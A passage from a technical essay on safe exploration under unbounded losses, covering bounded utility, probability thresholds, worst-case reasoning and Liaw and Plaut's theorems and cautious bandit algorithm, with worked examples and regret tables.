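| 1/7 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| 1/11 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 1/16 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 1/101 | 63.1 | 13.0 |
| 1/1,001 | 298 | 13.0 |
| none | infinite | 13.0 |

The first row supports Pindyck's claim that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, but the lower rows support Weitzman. He had anticipated this remedy and warns that a limit replaces infinity with a number that may be very large and that depends on where the limit is set, which nobody knows how to decide. He derives his floor from the value society puts on avoiding its destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is 1/101, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 1/1,001. With fat-tailed warming, lowering the floor from 1/101 to 1/1,001 makes the extra unit nearly five times as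 valuable.

Pindyck's cap on marginal utility works because consumption cannot fall below zero. A bandit learner's losses may have no such limit, and each extra unit of reward may be worth the same, so the cap would change nothing. The designer has to limit the disutility of the total loss instead.

This can make the learner reckless. Suppose the designer counts every loss above 1,000 as 1,000, and an act gains 1 with probability 0.9995 and causes a disaster with probability 0.0005. The act scores at least 0.9995 − 0.5, or about 0.5, so the learner takes it even if the disaster would lose a billion, which makes the true expected loss about 500,000. With a limit of 10,000, the act would score about −4 and the learner would refuse. The learner's observations do not affect the choice of limit.

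Without a limit, however, even a very unlikely danger can justify any expense. In another of Nordhaus's examples, society can deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's initial utility function, it should pay whether the chance of impact is 10^(−10) or 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus considers this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

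Millner adds that when a decision affects many people, total utility may be unbounded even if each person's utility is bounded, because a very small number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. A designer acting for a population therefore cannot assume that a limit suited to a typical member also suits the whole group.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A designer can instead ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, only the first 19 outcomes of the St Petersburg loss remain, and the expected loss is 19. With a threshold of one in a billion, the expected loss is 29.

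Nordhaus proposes a check on such thresholds. An engineer deciding how far from a fault line to build might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent annual chance, then repeat the analysis with thresholds of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the recommended distance stops changing, the engineer can safely ignore the very rare earthquakes. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy, and any answer reflects the chosen threshold. Weitzman makes the same objection to climate studies that exclude the worst outcomes as too speculative.

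A threshold can also make the decision depend on how the designer describes the outcomes. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a million counts if the designer treats it as one outcome. If the designer divides it into 100 equally likely variants, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and none counts. The designer can avoid this by applying the threshold to the total probability of all losses above a given size.

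Because small risks add up over many rounds, a threshold also has to apply to the whole run, like the earlier limit on the chance of catastrophe. Even then, the learner will ignore a loss of any size if it is improbable enough. Bounding utility has a similar effect. Millner cites a theorem by Chichilnisky, which implies that if utility is bounded, a strict preference between two gambles does not change when their outcomes are altered in any way on a set of events with small enough probability.

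### Preparing for the worst hypothesis

The arguments so far assume that the learner can assign a probability to every possibility. When it cannot, decision theorists call its uncertainty Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. The learner can then consider a set of hypotheses without weighting them and choose the act whose lowest expected reward across those hypotheses is highest. This is the maximin rule.

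The earlier act, which gains 10 or loses 50, has an expected reward of 10 − 60p, where p is the probability of the loss. This is positive if p is below 1/6. Under maximin, a learner that knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.15 should act, because the lowest expected reward is 1. If p could be as high as 0.2, the lowest expected reward is −2 and the learner should refuse, even though the act is worth 7 if p is 0.05. Whether the learner acts therefore depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. Maximin also can't rank the acts if each has an infinite expected loss under some hypothesis, because they all score minus infinity.

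In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a learner that uses ordinary probabilities for some questions and the worst case for others. In their trap-bandit experiment, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the learner does not know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, the action more likely to give 1 is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens on 1 per cent of pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds.

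The infra-Bayesian learner uses probabilities to judge which action is rewarded more often, but plans for the worst case on whether the world is safe. The ordinary Bayesian learners also assign a probability to the world being safe. There are two kinds: a greedy one that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and one that uses Thompson sampling.

| Chance that the world is risky | Learner | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
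|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
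| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

A short calculation explains most of the table. In a risky world, the better-paying action is a trap worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, so each pull adds 9.6 to regret compared with taking the action worth 0.3. If a Bayesian learner assigns probability q to a risky world, it values the trap at 0.7 − 10q and avoids it when q is above 0.04, because the value is then below 0.3. With a prior of 0.99, the greedy Bayesian therefore behaves like the infra-Bayesian learner. With a prior of 0.01, it values the trap at 0.6 and keeps taking it.

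Each harmless pull makes the misled Bayesian slightly more confident that the world is safe, until a catastrophe shows that it is not. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63 per cent, close to the observed rate of 65 per cent. Thompson sampling hardly helps, because it too starts from the wrong prior.

The experiment therefore shows that worst-case reasoning can protect a learner from a badly wrong prior, but it does not show that worst-case reasoning is better than Bayesian reasoning in general. The bad prior is wrong by a factor of 99, and a prior of only 0.05 would have been enough to make the greedy Bayesian avoid the higher-reward action after identifying it.

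In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian learner's caution leads to a median regret of 39.6, which means that it took the inferior action on 99 of the 100 rounds and lost 0.4 each time. By avoiding the better action, it also misses the only evidence that could show that action to be safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret remains linear.

Compared with a Bayesian whose prior is 0.01, the infra-Bayesian learner loses about 39 more in a typical safe world and saves about 600 in a typical risky one, so it does better on average if more than roughly 6 per cent of worlds are risky. But a designer who could estimate the share of risky worlds with confidence could give the Bayesian a suitable prior instead. Worst-case reasoning is most useful when the designer cannot make such an estimate but can list the dangers and put a limit on each. The experiment gives the infra-Bayesian learner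 this information from the start, namely that traps may exist and how large a loss they can cause.

Neither action in the experiment is a true refusal. The learner has to take one of them before it knows which is the trap, which accounts for some of the 4 per cent catastrophe rate. The worst-case expected reward of a first trial is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 9.3 = −4.5. If a greedy maximin learner could abstain for a reward of 0, it would do so on every round and never find the harmless action, which would have given it a total reward of about 30 over the run.

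## Checking whether any exploration is safe

A learner that never takes an untried action cannot discover which ones are harmless. It has to explore to do better, but without prior information it cannot do so without risking an unlimited loss. Having one safe action and a limit on how quickly rewards fall sometimes makes safe exploration possible, and two theorems by Liaw and Plaut show when these conditions are not enough.

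### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner faces two untried actions. One gives a reward of M on every round and the other gives −M, where M can be any positive number, and the learner does not know which is which. Liaw and Plaut call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Before the first trial, the learner has no information that distinguishes the two actions. It can only try the first action with some probability q and the second otherwise. It then chooses wrongly with probability q if the first action is the bad one, and with probability 1 − q if the second is. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, and a wrong choice adds 2M to regret, so the expected regret is at least M in one of the two cases. No learner can guarantee less expected regret on this trial than a fair coin flip, which gives M in both cases, and M has no limit.

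An option to abstain for a reward of 0 doesn't help here, because abstaining gives up M on every round. If M is a million and there are 1,000 rounds, always abstaining has a regret of a billion, while guessing once and then sticking with the better action has an expected regret of a million.

The comparison changes if gains are bounded and losses are not. If the good action gives only 1 and the bad one still loses a million, always declining has a regret of 1,000, while guessing has an expected regret of about 500,000. Liaw and Plaut assume this asymmetry, arguing that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

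Older versions of the problem, such as Marcus Hutter's heaven and hell example, keep rewards bounded and make the consequences permanent. Hutter discusses the example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and uses it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* to show that no single agent can do well in both possible worlds.

Playing for longer does not help either. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents whose performance approaches the best still attainable in any environment from a very general class. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, the agent eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, concludes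 that only prior knowledge about the environment can overcome this difficulty.

### A model with one safe action

Liaw and Plaut supply some of that knowledge by making one of the two actions safe. Each of the T rounds goes as follows:

1. The learner sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers. The inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which the learner does not know.
2. The learner abstains or commits.
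3. If it abstains, its reward is 0 and it learns nothing about committing. If it commits, it runs an existing policy and sees the reward r(x) plus sub-Gaussian noise.

The model makes three assumptions about r(x), the mean reward for committing:

- It is never above 1, but it has no lower limit.
- It is Lipschitz with constant L.
- It is positive at the origin, the point where all n numbers are zero. The origin represents a fully familiar input, and distance from it measures how far out-of-distribution an input is.

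Regret on a round is the larger of r(x) and 0, minus the mean reward of the learner's choice.

Under the last two assumptions, a commit at distance d loses less than L × d on average. The learner sees each input before it chooses, so it can calculate this limit in advance if it knows L.

The third assumption also makes learning worthwhile. Without it, committing might be harmful everywhere, in which case a learner that always abstained would have no regret.

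### Why the first commit needs caution

The first theorem concerns input distributions for which the average distance from the origin is infinite. For any such distribution, some reward function that meets all three assumptions gives infinite expected regret to every learner that always commits on the first round.

The proof uses the function r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. This function equals 1 at the origin, is never higher, and falls by exactly L per unit of distance, so it meets the assumptions. Let x₁ be the first input. Then:

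1. Expected total regret is at least the expected regret on round 1, because no round has negative regret.
2. The learner commits on round 1, so its regret there is the larger of r(x₁) and 0, minus r(x₁).
3. The larger of r(x₁) and 0 is at least 0, so this regret is at least −r(x₁), which equals L‖x₁‖ − 1.
4. The expected value of L‖x₁‖ − 1 is L times the mean distance, minus 1. The mean distance is infinite, so the expected regret is infinite too.

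Liaw and Plaut note that the result also holds if the learner first abstains for a fixed number of rounds, or if it commits on the first round with only some constant probability.

The learner needs to check the distance before it commits. Suppose L is 1 and the probability that an input lies farther away than d is 1/d, for every d above 1. Half of the inputs are within a distance of 2, but the mean distance is infinite. If the learner commits only within a distance of 100, its expected loss on the first round is less than ln 100, or about 4.6, whatever the reward function. The inputs it refuses make up 1 per cent of the total and are worth at most 1 each, so refusing them adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss.

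The expected loss can be finite without a sharp cut-off. If the learner commits with probability 1/d at distance d, its expected loss is below 1, because each input contributes less than d × 1/d. This learner refuses half of all inputs on average and can still lose a million on one round, though the chance of that is about one in two trillion. A designer who cannot accept such a loss, however unlikely, needs the cut-off.

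The theorem does not apply if the mean distance is finite, because a careless first commit then has an expected loss of less than L times the mean distance. But a sample of inputs cannot establish that their mean distance is finite, for the same reason that a sample of losses cannot establish that the mean loss is finite.

### When every input is far away

Caution works in that example because half the inputs are close to the origin. By the second theorem, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds.

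The proof compares two possible reward functions and shows that no learner can do well under both:

1. Let r⁻(x) = 1 − L‖x‖ and r⁺(x) = 1. Both meet the three assumptions. At distance T, committing gives 1 − LT under r⁻ and 1 under r⁺. Once T is above 1/L, the best policy is to abstain on every round under r⁻ and to commit on every round under r⁺.
2. Let a fair coin, hidden from the learner, decide which function is true. The learner's regret under one of the functions must be at least as high as its average regret over both, so a lower bound on the average is enough.
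3. Until its first commit, the learner sees only inputs and the results of abstaining, which follow the same distribution under both functions. The probability that it ever commits, p, is therefore also the same under both.
4. Suppose it does commit at some point. With probability 1/2 the true function is r⁻, and the first commit alone adds LT − 1 to regret. Under r⁺ the regret is at least 0. The average is therefore at least (LT − 1)/2.
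5. Suppose it never commits. With probability 1/2 the true function is r⁺, and the learner has given up 1 on each of T rounds. The average is at least T/2.
6. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

average regret ≥ p × (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − p) × T/2.

The weights p and 1 − p sum to one, so the right-hand side is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2. When T ≥ 2/L, (LT − 1)/2 is at least LT/4, so the right-hand side is at least the smaller of LT/4 and T/2, which grows linearly in T. For every such T, the learner has at least this much regret under at least one of the two functions, so its regret cannot be sublinear under both.

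Liaw and Plaut's published proof ends with a weaker bound, the smaller of p and 1 − p multiplied by the smaller of the two amounts. For a learner that always abstains, p is 0, so this bound is 0 even though the learner loses T under r⁺. Using the weighted average instead fixes this problem, and the theorem still holds.

### How far is too far

The theorem describes how regret grows with T, but a designer usually cares about one particular horizon. The table is for T = 1,000, with every input at distance 1,000. It assumes that r⁻ and r⁺ are the only possibilities and that one trial distinguishes them. The second learner commits on the first round and then does whatever that trial shows to be best.

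| L | Reward for committing under r⁻ | Worst regret if the learner always abstains | Worst regret if it commits once to find out | Lower bound for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −9 | 1,000 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | −99 | 1,000 | 99 | 49.5 |
| 1 | −999 | 1,000 | 999 | 499.5 |
| 10 | −9,999 | 1,000 | 9,999 | 500 |

In the first row, the learner risks 9 to find out whether it could earn 1,000, which is worthwhile even though every input is a thousand units from familiar inputs. In the last row, it risks about ten times what it could gain. To decide whether a trial is worth the risk, the designer therefore has to compare L times the distance, not the distance alone, with the most that the learner could earn over the remaining rounds.

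Liaw and Plaut say that a learner must abstain on every round when all inputs are far out-of-distribution, but their proof does not establish this for expected regret, their stated objective. With L = 1, a learner that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to make the trial has an expected regret of 499.5 under r⁻ and 500 under r⁺. Its worst-case expected regret is half that of always abstaining. But if r⁻ is true, half of its runs include a single loss of 999. The argument for always abstaining depends on refusing to risk such a loss, which is a different objective from minimizing expected regret.

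The theorem also lets the inputs move farther away as T grows. Under any fixed distribution, the share of inputs beyond a given distance shrinks towards zero as that distance increases, and Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm with sublinear regret for every such distribution. That result offers little help to a designer with 1,000 rounds and inputs at distance 1,000. The figures in the table apply in that case whether or not the distribution would change with a longer horizon.

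### Knowledge that makes learning possible

Smoothness doesn't help in the second theorem because the learner cannot choose its inputs. If it could, it could explore outwards from a safe point. Suppose L is 1 and the learner knows that committing at the origin gives a reward of 1. The reward must then be at least 0 anywhere within a distance of 1, so a trial at distance 1 is safe. If the reward there is also 1, a trial at distance 2 is safe, and under r⁺ about 1,000 steps would take the learner to distance 1,000. Under r⁻ the reward at distance 1 is 0, so the learner would stop there without losing anything. With noisy rewards, it would need several trials at each step and a margin for error. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents an algorithm of this kind, which tests only settings that are safe with high probability and looks among them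 for ones likely to raise the reward or enlarge the safe set.

The proof needs the two reward functions to look identical until the first commit, and it needs that commit to be very harmful under one of them. Each of the following kinds of knowledge can remove at least one of those conditions:

- With a known constraint, the learner can replace any unsafe action with a safe one, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), although Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that defining a safe set in advance can take a great deal of prior knowledge.
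- With smoothness around a safe point, the learner can extend the safe region by choosing its own trials, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) lists what the standard guarantee needs, including a known Lipschitz constant and at least one input known to be safe.
- With a baseline that meets the safety requirement with slack, the learner can use the slack to pay for experiments, as Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, do for mean rewards between 0 and 1, but Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove for a related problem that the unavoidable regret grows as the slack shrinks.
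- With a mentor, the learner can see what a safer policy would do without testing the alternatives, and Plaut and colleagues assume that it can apply the answer to similar inputs.
- With a prior that gives the true theory of the world some weight, the learner can reject actions whose probability of harm might be too high, using bounds that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive from the evidence for each theory.

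## Running a learner that explores only near familiar inputs

In Liaw and Plaut's model, a commit at distance d from the origin loses less than L × d on average. Their algorithm uses this bound to identify the inputs where the expected loss from a mistake is tolerable. The learner explores freely on those inputs and abstains on all others.

### The algorithm

The learner has to know the horizon T, the Lipschitz constant L and the noise level σ. The designer also chooses two lengths. One is m, the radius of a ball around the origin, and the other is w, the side of the cubes into which the learner divides the space of inputs. If each input is a single number, the ball is the interval from −m to m and each cube is an interval of length w. For inputs made up of n numbers, the learner proceeds as follows:

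1. Divide the space into cubes of side w, and keep every cube that contains at least one point within distance m of the origin. Together these cubes form the trusted region.
2. Give each of these cubes a count k and an average reward, both starting at 0.
3. When an input arrives, find its cube. If the cube is outside the trusted region, abstain.
4. If the cube is in the trusted region, add up its average reward, a confidence radius γ(k) and the quantity L√n × w. If the total is below 0, abstain.
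5. Otherwise commit, observe the reward, and update the cube's count and average.

The confidence radius is infinite when k is 0. After that it is

γ(k) = √(b/k), where b = 2(σ² + nL²w²) × ln(2T⁴).

It allows for the noise in each reward and for differences in mean reward between inputs in the same cube. The leading 2 in b comes from the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality for sub-Gaussian sums, as given in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Liaw and Plaut leave this constant unspecified.

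The last quantity in step 4 reflects the size of the cube. The cube's farthest corners are √n × w apart, so no input in it can have a mean reward more than L√n × w above the cube's mean. If the total is below 0, committing is very probably harmful everywhere in the cube, and the learner certifies the cube as harmful. It never commits there again, so the average and count no longer change and the certificate is permanent.

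The trusted region consists of whole cubes, so it extends slightly beyond the ball, but never farther than R = m + √n × w from the origin. Committing anywhere in the region therefore loses less than L × R on average, even when the learner's estimates are wrong.

### Optimism inside the ball

The learner abstains outside the trusted region. Inside it, the learner uses the same optimistic reasoning as UCB and commits unless the highest reward consistent with the evidence is negative. It always commits on its first visit to a cube in the region, even at the edge, where the loss may be close to L × R.

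A more cautious learner would explore outwards from a safe point, testing only inputs it could already prove safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes one such algorithm, SafeOpt, by Sui and colleagues. SafeOpt would never reach a profitable area beyond a band of harmful inputs. Liaw and Plaut's learner would find that area if it lay inside the ball, but would also lose some reward in the harmful band.

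The learner can still lose up to about L × R per round inside the trusted region, and the designer has accepted that risk in exchange for information. If even one loss of that size would be catastrophic, the region is too large.

### An example with half a million rounds

Suppose each input is a number drawn from a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that the mean distance from the origin is infinite. The mean reward for committing at x is 1 − |x|, so the learner should commit between −1 and 1 and abstain everywhere else. Let T = 500,000, L = 1 and the noise variance be 1.

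Liaw and Plaut set m to ln T and w to T^(−1/(n+2)), which is T^(−1/3) here. The ball then has a radius of 13.1, and the cubes are about 2,080 intervals of length 0.0126. b is 106.4, so the confidence radius is 10.3/√k. The figures in this example come from putting these values into the algorithm's formulas, not from Liaw and Plaut's paper. For simplicity, each interval's average reward is taken to equal its true mean.

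In the interval at x = 5, the mean reward is −4. After one commit, the total in step 4 is −4 + 10.3 + 0.01, or about 6.3, so the learner commits again on the next input there. The total is 0.2 after six commits and −0.1 after the seventh, when the learner stops committing. Of the 77 inputs expected in this interval over the whole run, it commits on the first 7, losing 28 in total, and abstains on the other 70.

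At x = 1.5 the mean reward is only −0.5, so the confidence radius has to shrink much further before their sum becomes negative. That takes 448 of about 617 expected visits and loses 224 in reward. The table gives the same calculation for other intervals. Its last column shows how many commits would guarantee a certificate if the average could be wrong by as much as the confidence radius.

| Position x | Mean reward | Expected visits | Commits before certifying | Expected loss | Commits that guarantee a certificate |
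|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 907 | about 13,900 | 91 | about 55,700 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 617 | 448 | 224 | 1,792 |
| 2 | −1 | 401 | 110 | 110 | 437 |
| 5 | −4 | 77 | 7 | 28 | 27 |
| 13 | −12 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 3 |

The learner stops committing sooner in worse intervals. At 1.1, stopping would take far more visits than the learner gets, so it keeps committing until the run ends. The same is true of most intervals between 1 and about 1.4, but each mistake there loses little.

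The learner's expected regret, summed over all intervals on both sides of the origin, is about 74,000. About 10,000 of this comes from the mildly harmful intervals that the learner never certifies, and the rest comes from the other intervals before it certifies them. A learner that always abstained would have a regret of about 140,000, because it would miss the rewards between −1 and 1.

About 24,200 inputs, or 4.8 per cent, fall outside the ball, and the learner is right to refuse them all. The farthest of the 500,000 inputs has a median distance of about 459,000. Committing on that input alone would typically lose more than three times what always abstaining loses over the whole run. The learner's mean loss in each round is at most about 12.

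Much of the loss of 74,000 is avoidable, because the algorithm tests every interval separately even though the Lipschitz condition links them. After 27 commits at x = 5, which lose 108 in total, the learner has enough evidence that the mean reward there is below −2. Committing must then be harmful everywhere between 3 and 7, but the algorithm still loses about 10,000 testing the roughly 317 intervals in that range. A learner that made this inference could not avoid all of that loss, because it doesn't choose which inputs arrive first. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their algorithm ignores what a commit shows about neighbouring cubes, and suggest that a learner could expand the trusted region around cubes it has found to be good.

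### The regret bound

Let ν̄(r) be the probability that an input lies at distance r or more from the origin. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and m and w take the values above, expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × ν̄(ln T).

On their conference poster, Liaw and Plaut call the first term "discretization error" and the second "tail error". The discretization error comes from losses inside the trusted region and grows more slowly than T for any fixed n. The tail error is the expected number of inputs at least ln T from the origin. Under any fixed distribution, ν̄(ln T) goes to zero as T grows, so the tail error also grows more slowly than T and regret is sublinear.

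The proof first shows that the learner's estimates are almost certainly accurate. It then bounds the losses from clearly harmful cubes, from cubes near the boundary between good and bad, and from inputs outside the trusted region. Below, μ is the mean reward for committing over the inputs that fall in a cube, and h = L√n × w is the most that the reward at any input in the cube can differ from μ.

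Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the learner's estimates when rewards are independent, but the learner's past results influence when it commits. Following Slivkins, Liaw and Plaut therefore imagine a tape of rewards drawn in advance for each cube. Each time the learner commits in a cube, it reads the next reward from that cube's tape. This gives the same distribution of results as the real process because the learner treats all inputs in a cube alike, so its decision to commit doesn't depend on where in the cube the input fell.

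The average of the first k rewards on a tape differs from μ by more than γ(k) with probability at most 1/T⁴. Each of the N cubes has at most T possible values of k, so the probability that any average is ever outside its confidence radius is at most N × T/T⁴ = N/T³. This is at most 1/T when N ≤ T², which holds for all large enough T because N grows more slowly than T. Liaw and Plaut obtain the same 1/T by counting only the cubes in which the learner commits. Counting every cube is simpler because the learner's results affect which cubes it commits in.

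If an estimate fails, the learner loses at most L × R in each round by committing and at most 1 by abstaining. Regret over T rounds is then at most T × (1 + L × R). Estimates fail with probability 1/T, so this case adds at most 1 + L × R to expected regret. This step relies on the trusted region to limit losses.

**Commits needed to certify a cube.** Now suppose that every estimate is accurate. A cube's average is then at most μ + γ(k), so the total in step 4 is at most μ + 2γ(k) + h. If μ is below −h, this is negative once γ(k) is less than half of |μ| − h. Putting in the formula for γ(k), the learner certifies the cube by the time that

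k > 4b/(|μ| − h)².

This gives the last column of the table. Apart from rounding, each entry is four times the number needed when the average equals the true mean, because the average may be too high by a full confidence radius.

**Loss in a clearly harmful cube.** Call a cube clearly harmful if μ is below −(2L√n + 1) × w. Its |μ| is then more than twice h, so |μ| − h is at least |μ|/2, and the learner commits there at most 1 + 16b/μ² times. Each of these commits loses at most |μ| + h, which is less than 2|μ|. Multiplying the two gives a total loss of at most

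2|μ| + 32b/|μ|.

The first part of the loss is largest in the worst cubes, and the second is largest in the mildest. Since |μ| is between w and LR, the loss in one cube is at most 2LR + 32b/w.

The trusted region fits inside a ball of radius R. If v is the volume of a ball of radius 1, there can be at most v × (R/w)^n cubes. Multiplying this number by the loss per cube gives an upper bound on the total loss from all clearly harmful cubes.

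**Cubes near the boundary.** In the remaining cubes, μ is at least −(2L√n + 1) × w. The learner may never certify these cubes, but each commit in them loses at most (3L√n + 1) × w, because the reward at any input is at most h below the cube's mean. Over T rounds, these commits lose at most (3L√n + 1) × wT in total.

Outside the trusted region, the learner may abstain when committing would have been better. Each such abstention loses at most 1 and occurs only on an input more than m from the origin, so the expected total loss is at most T × ν̄(m).

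The learner also abstains inside the trusted region, in the cubes it has certified. Liaw and Plaut skip these cubes in their written proof and state that the learner always commits inside the region. The gap is easy to fill. If the estimates are accurate, μ is at most the average plus γ(k), and no mean reward in the cube is more than h above μ. Every mean reward in the cube is therefore at most the total in step 4, which is negative, so abstaining is right throughout the cube and adds no regret.

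Adding the parts together gives

expected regret ≤ 1 + LR + v(R/w)^n × (2LR + 32b/w) + (3L√n + 1)wT + T × ν̄(m).

Replacing m with ln T and w with T^(−1/(n+2)) produces the theorem.

The constants in the bound are large. In the example with Cauchy inputs, the right-hand side is about 560 million, although the calculated regret is only about 74,000 and a learner that always abstains loses at most 500,000. Most of the excess comes from the term 32b/w, which treats every cube in the region as if its mean reward were just below zero. When the reward is 1 − |x|, few cubes are like that. Expected regret in the example grows roughly as T^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the first term of the bound grows as T^(2/3). Liaw and Plaut suggest that formally assuming a limit on how often rewards come close to zero could lead to better guarantees.

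### Choosing the size of the cubes

Smaller cubes make the reward more nearly constant within each one, so the learner loses less near the boundary. But there are then more of them to test, and the learner can tolerate milder harm only after more commits in each. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the two main terms inside the region are

w^(−(n+1)) for testing harmful cubes, and w × T for cubes near the boundary.

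The first term falls as w rises and the second grows, so their sum has the lowest order when they are equal. They are equal when w^(n+2) = 1/T, or w = T^(−1/(n+2)), which makes both terms T^((n+1)/(n+2)).

Standard bandit theory has the same trade-off. Slivkins describes a method for inputs between 0 and 1 that rounds each input to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and runs a separate copy of a bandit algorithm at each point. With a spacing of e, the rounding adds at most e × LT to regret, and the copies together add about √(T/e). The best spacing gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Liaw and Plaut's first term has the same exponent when n is 1. So for one-dimensional inputs, unbounded losses don't worsen this part of the rate, because the learner stays in a region where losses are bounded.

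Each extra dimension makes the problem harder. In the table, T = 500,000 and m = ln T, and the estimated number of cubes is the volume of the ball divided by the volume of a cube.

| Numbers per input, n | Side of a cube, w | Cubes in the ball | Power of T in the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 2,080 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 380,000 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 24 billion | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.92 |

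With five numbers per input, there are about 48,000 cubes for every round. Unless the inputs cluster in a tiny part of the ball, nearly every input falls in a cube the learner has not visited. The learner then commits almost every time and hardly ever uses what it has learned. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their bound is most meaningful when n is small. They mention that some kinds of structure might help, such as inputs that really vary in only a few dimensions.

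### Choosing the size of the ball

A larger ball means fewer refusals but more cubes to test and larger possible losses. Liaw and Plaut choose ln T because it works for every fixed input distribution. Since ln T grows without limit, the share of inputs outside the ball goes to zero. It also grows slowly enough that the number of cubes rises only by a power of ln T.

How much the learner loses by refusing distant inputs depends on the tail of the input distribution. The table shows the expected number of inputs outside the ball when T is 500,000.

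| Distribution of distance from the origin | Inputs outside the ball | How the number changes as T grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs with variance 5 | 0.002 | goes to zero |
| Probability of exceeding r is e^(−r/2) | 707 | grows as √T |
| Cauchy inputs | 24,200 | grows as T/ln T |
| Probability of exceeding r is 1/√r | 138,000 | grows as T/√(ln T) |

In the last two rows, the number of refusals is barely sublinear. With Cauchy inputs, squaring the number of rounds only halves the share that the learner refuses, so going from 500,000 rounds to 250 billion would reduce it from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent. Each refusal is treated as a loss of 1 in the theorem, which overstates the loss when committing at those inputs would have been harmful anyway.

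Liaw and Plaut call this dependence on distant inputs unavoidable, citing their impossibility result for inputs that move outwards as T grows. But a larger ball can do better for a fixed distribution with a known tail. If the tail follows a power law, they suggest setting m to a small power of T.

For Cauchy inputs in one dimension, balancing all the terms in the proof gives m = T^(1/4) and w = T^(−1/4). Regret is then of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of T/ln T. But over a trillion rounds the ball's radius would be 1,000 instead of about 28, and with L = 1 a single commit could have an expected loss of nearly 1,000. A designer who minimises expected regret would accept this, but might not if they also wanted to limit the worst single loss.

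Such a designer can choose the largest acceptable mean loss, D, and keep m + √n × w no greater than D/L. With D = 100 and L = 20, for example, the trusted region can extend to a distance of 5. The formula m = ln T doesn't depend on L or on the units in which the designer measures distance. A radius of 13.1 metres might be harmless, but 13.1 kilometres would allow losses a thousand times larger. These differences affect only constants in the theorem, but they determine how much the learner can lose on one round. If the designer doesn't enlarge the ball for longer runs, regret may become linear, because the share of inputs outside the ball no longer shrinks.

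The learner also needs to know T to set m and w. Liaw and Plaut point to the doubling trick, described by Slivkins, which restarts the algorithm in phases of 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on. Slivkins comments that forgetting everything after each phase is not very practical. This learner would commit again in places it had already certified as harmful. A designer could avoid some of those losses by keeping the old certificates, since a harmful place stays harmful when the cubes around it change size.

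### What optimism achieves when gaps are bounded

*Contextual Bandits for Unbounded Context Distributions* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) offers a comparison for judging how much refusing distant inputs slows the learner down. It also assumes Lipschitz rewards and allows inputs at any distance, but it limits the gap between the best and worst actions to a fixed amount.

In the simpler of their two methods, the learner estimates an action's reward at a new input from the k nearest earlier inputs at which it took that action. It averages the rewards it received there, adds a bonus for noise, and adds L times the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. It then takes the action with the highest total. An action the learner has never tried near the new input therefore gets a large bonus, so the learner tends to choose it. Liaw and Plaut's learner also multiplies L by a distance, but it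 uses the result as an upper bound on possible harm and declines to act when that bound is too large.

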